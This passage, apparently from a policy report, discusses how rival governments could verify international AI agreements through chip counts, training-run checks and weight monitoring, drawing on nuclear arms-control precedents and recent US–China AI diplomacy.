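Specialists may also take less care if somebody else will be blamed. PwC, one of the world's largest accounting networks, raised a similar concern about the draft group-audit standard, warning that by diminishing the responsibility of component auditors, it "places excessive sole responsibility on the group engagement partner." PwC's firms do such work and have an interest in how much liability it carries, but the concern is reasonable, because a lead auditor with a background in chip logistics can sign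 off on a cryptographic check of a training run without being able to judge it.

A narrower role would meet most of these objections. The lead would receive the hand-off records, the list of what each audit covered and the specialists' conclusions, but no weights, training code or maps of secure rooms. It would be responsible for ensuring that the audits' scopes leave no gaps between them and that the hashes and totals agree. Each specialist would sign its own findings and could report a serious one directly to the regulator, so the lead could not suppress it.

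Hashes and conclusions don't show whether a specialist did the work well. Under the group-audit standard, the group auditor should be closely involved and review the component auditors' files where necessary. A lead AI auditor would need a similar right to inspect the evidence on the specialist's premises, at least when two reports conflict. If it used that right in every audit, it would gradually gather all the information that the separate audits were meant to keep apart.

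## Could rival governments check each other stage by stage?

Rival governments could probably start counting each other's declared AI chips soon after agreeing to do so. Checking training runs would be harder, and nobody has a convincing way to check what a rival does with its model weights.

A state is harder to audit than a company because it can give orders to everyone whose evidence an auditor would compare. It can tell the cloud operator to alter its bills, the electricity supplier to change its meter readings and the accounting firm to sign the report. Separate auditors and signed hand-off records therefore offer even less protection than they do inside a company that owns every stage. A foreign auditor needs evidence from its own inspectors, from suppliers abroad, or from satellites and spies. Rival governments would each face this problem. Chinese officials, for example, would have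 little reason to trust a chip count from Nvidia, an American company.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on fooling the inspectors. They want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, which would stretch a 90-day run to about 25 years.

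### Inspections now, new hardware later

For chips, Scher and Thiergart describe one approach that governments could begin immediately and another that is at least two years away. In the immediate approach, each country declares its AI data centres and lists the chips in them. Foreign inspectors visit, check a random sample and install cameras, and guards from both sides watch the exits. The later approach relies on signed and timed responses from the chips, so fewer inspectors would need to enter the building. Existing chips can do some of this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips' secret keys are safe from a leading intelligence service.

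Fitting existing chips with the sealed security processors described earlier might be quicker than designing new chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year.

The two approaches offer different things at each stage:

| Stage | Possible with existing technology | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Counts, cameras and guarded exits show that declared chips stay in place | Signed location answers, with less access to buildings |
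| Training | Limits on the connections between groups of chips make a large run impractical | Re-running declared work in a data centre both sides trust; sealed processors that record or restrict work |
| Weights | Joint monitoring of network lines makes some transfers harder | Security that can stop a leading state; protected hardware to show that the tested model is the one in use |

The connection limits are the most promising near-term check on training because inspectors would not need to see any code. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry text answers easily, but it would delay the much larger updates exchanged during training.

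If the model has 100 billion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, one exchange is 1.6 × 10^12 bits and takes about 4.4 hours at 100 Mbit/s. A run that exchanged updates at each of 10,000 steps would need about five years for the exchanges alone. But if the developer found a way to exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the 20 exchanges would take less than four days. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit to 1 Mbit/s, so that the 20 exchanges took about a year. At 32 bits per token, though, the group could then serve only about 600 users at 50 tokens a second each. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limits may stop working if training methods change and could rule out permitted work with images or video.

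They are least optimistic about model weights. Inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a dangerous model, which is realistic only if the weights stay in a few closely watched buildings from the start. The rival would also need proof that the owner had not secretly removed a copy.

### Why track chips instead of searching for data centres?

A government could split a forbidden training run among many ordinary-looking buildings. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s in 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a satellite analyst would have many legitimate data centres to rule out. Even if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government could afford it.

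The search also gets harder every year. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, so in five years one of those sites might need only 0.6 megawatts to do the same computing.

Searching for buildings would also pick up too many sites that aren't used for AI. More than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity goes to other work, and some of the buildings run governments' classified networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. If inspectors record every chip as it leaves the factory, they don't have to recognise it from space later. Scher and Thiergart would still use intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites, but mainly as a backup.

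This argument is convincing for future chips but weaker for the millions already sold, because a government could leave some of them out of its declaration.

### The UN's four routes

The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board's brief of June 2025 divides the possible checks into four routes:

- audits by people, which require some access and trust
- software that leaves records which are difficult to falsify
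- hardware that attests to what developers and operators have done
- protection for whistleblowers who confirm or dispute their employers' claims

State secrecy weakens whistleblowing more than the other checks. An engineer who reveals a secret military project may face prison for espionage, and the government that would have to protect the engineer is the one under suspicion. A treaty could let inspectors interview staff in private, but a frightened employee would probably also need an offer of asylum.

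The board finds hardware especially attractive where the parties can't agree on a human auditor. Its experts disagreed widely about whether hardware would work between states. The most optimistic expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. The board also warns that developers could avoid location-based controls by renting chips in another country, so an agreement between two governments would need help from the countries that host their companies' data centres.

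### What nuclear inspectors were allowed to see

Rivals have sometimes accepted close inspection under nuclear treaties. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors could look inside the front of a missile and count its warheads, but a soft cover hid their design. Hosts escorted the inspectors and checked their equipment. At three missile assembly plants, foreign monitors lived nearby and checked large objects leaving the site, but never went inside.

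An AI treaty could copy much of this. Inspectors could read serial numbers while panels hid the network layout, and they could watch a data centre's exits without seeing its screens. But chips, unlike missiles, fit in a suitcase, so monitors would have to search far smaller packages. Weights can also leave through a cable without passing the gate.

These arrangements took decades to build. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the SALT I agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, so each side relied mainly on satellites. On-site inspections came with the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and START I extended them to long-range missiles in 1991. The IAEA's inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities.

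However, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to sites that inspectors visited, and the world discovered how close Iraq was to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location, but the IAEA still finds suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies.

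Baker reports no known major failure under the strongest versions of these systems. That is encouraging, but few states are known to have tried to cheat under them, so the systems have had few known tests.

The comparison with AI fails in other ways. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but a training run leaves no similar residue. Nuclear inspectors also never had to work out what a computer had calculated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful system in advance. This objection applies strongly to checks on what a model can do, but hardly at all to counting chips.

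The IAEA aims to inspect often enough to notice missing material before a state can turn it into a bomb, usually every one, three or twelve months. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days, it could finish nine months before the next annual inspection.

### Chips made in China

A registry kept by American or allied companies would not list the AI chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* puts Huawei's expected capacity for 2026 at 750,000 chips, to be shared among all Chinese AI companies. The article gives no source for this figure, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

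The same article reports leaked comments to investors by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive. Liang reportedly said that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8 per cent. He expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable". An executive talking to investors may exaggerate a supplier's failings, and leaked remarks often lack context.

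If both figures are roughly right, Liang's 200,000 chips would be more than a quarter of Huawei's yearly capacity. The Chinese government could assign that many to one secret project, and a registry of Nvidia chips would show nothing unusual. But companies already short of chips would notice if so many disappeared, and foreign intelligence agencies might hear about it. The next few years are therefore a good time to start counting, while chips are scarce and before Chinese production grows.

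Beijing has reasons to refuse, since an honest count would show Washington how well US export controls were working and would have to include any smuggled American chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand, Transformer reports. A treaty might need an amnesty for smuggled chips, because an honest declaration would otherwise give prosecutors evidence.

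China would also want equal access to the factories that supply American companies, the most important of which are in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, so even deciding who should sign the inspection agreement could be difficult.

### Who should do the inspecting?

An international inspectorate would employ staff from many countries, as the IAEA does. Under paired national auditors, American inspectors would examine Chinese sites and Chinese inspectors American ones, as in the missile treaties. A neutral third country could instead keep the records or host the equipment. Each arrangement would expose different secrets:

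| Stage | International inspectorate | Paired national auditors | Neutral third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Every member's sites and computing capacity, known to one body | The rival's sites and capacity, useful for sabotage or targeting | Both countries' chip lists, in one place that spies could attack |
| Training | Data and methods, if inspectors from many countries see the records | Data and methods, to the rival with the most to gain from them | Data and checkpoints, if its sealed cluster leaks |
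| Weights | Locations and security weaknesses of every member's models | A rival's view of the doors, cables and guards around the weights | The model itself, if the country stores a usable copy |

Pairing auditors from rival governments seems most suitable for chips. Each side would trust its own inspectors to look hard for violations. The secrets at risk are mostly the chips' locations and numbers, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the same kinds of information about their missiles. But inspectors might make accusations for political reasons, so both sides would need a procedure for examining a disputed chip together.

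Rivals would need more distance from each other when checking training records. The United Nations board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard jointly. Such a centre could house Shavit's trusted cluster for checking training transcripts. Cankaya's low-trust design would put a similar sealed room inside the monitored data centre, which avoids sending the files abroad. A small neutral country might struggle to keep American and Chinese hackers out, so joint guards would matter more than the country's neutrality.

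A rival's engineers should not enter the building where model weights are stored, since even a short visit could help a later theft. The owner could instead give the rival government hashes of the registered files and let it monitor the building's exits and the amount of data sent over outgoing cables. This would make a large transfer harder to hide, but it would not show whether the owner had copied the weights before monitoring began.

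An international inspectorate would be most useful if many countries joined, because two governments can't easily inspect all the places where their companies rent chips. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, enough to buy 5,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. Enforcement is a bigger problem than cost. The IAEA reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. A similar AI agency could therefore expose a violation by either country but would depend on other governments to respond.

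### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have not publicly put verification on the agenda. In September 2026, they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

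US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors agree on which models are dangerous. But he did not mention chip counts, inspections or checks on training. A warning channel also relies on each country to report its own accidents.

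Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American rule on remote access to chips. The same day, Trump rejected global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

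Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side could verify this by counting chips or re-running training, because the promise concerns what officers do with a finished system. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Verification may come up in private, but the public disputes over chips suggest that an agreement to inspect chips is not close.

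### Would incomplete checks deter cheating?

Sceptics argue that AI will change faster than any treaty. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in one year would need about 1,100 two years later. They also expect that AI systems far more capable than today's could help a state break the security on which verification depends. States also sometimes keep to agreements without formal checks because they would lose more than they gained by breaking them. American intelligence agencies expected Russia to keep to the Moscow Treaty of 2002 for this reason.

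Supporters of partial verification reply that it can work without catching every violation. A government has to weigh what it would gain by cheating unnoticed against what it would lose if caught. If the gain is G, the loss is L and the chance of detection is p, cheating doesn't pay on average when:

p > G / (G + L)

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a detection chance above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must exceed 90 per cent. Incomplete checks may therefore deter a government that wants a slightly better model, but probably not one that believes it is about to win a permanent military advantage. Harsher penalties would lower the required chance of detection, though a government may doubt that its rival would impose them.

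According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility covered by the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards in about 50 years. Several states built secret facilities instead, which supports the sceptics' case. But building a second set of facilities takes money and time and gives intelligence agencies more to find. A state that had to hide its AI chips from inspectors would face similar difficulties, especially while it had too few chips for its own companies.

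Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand when they have the political will. The United States and China could each open one commercial data centre to the other's inspectors to count the chips, without access to code or weights. That would catch almost no serious cheating at first, but both governments would learn how long a count takes, how often honest records contain mistakes and what inspectors discover by accident.
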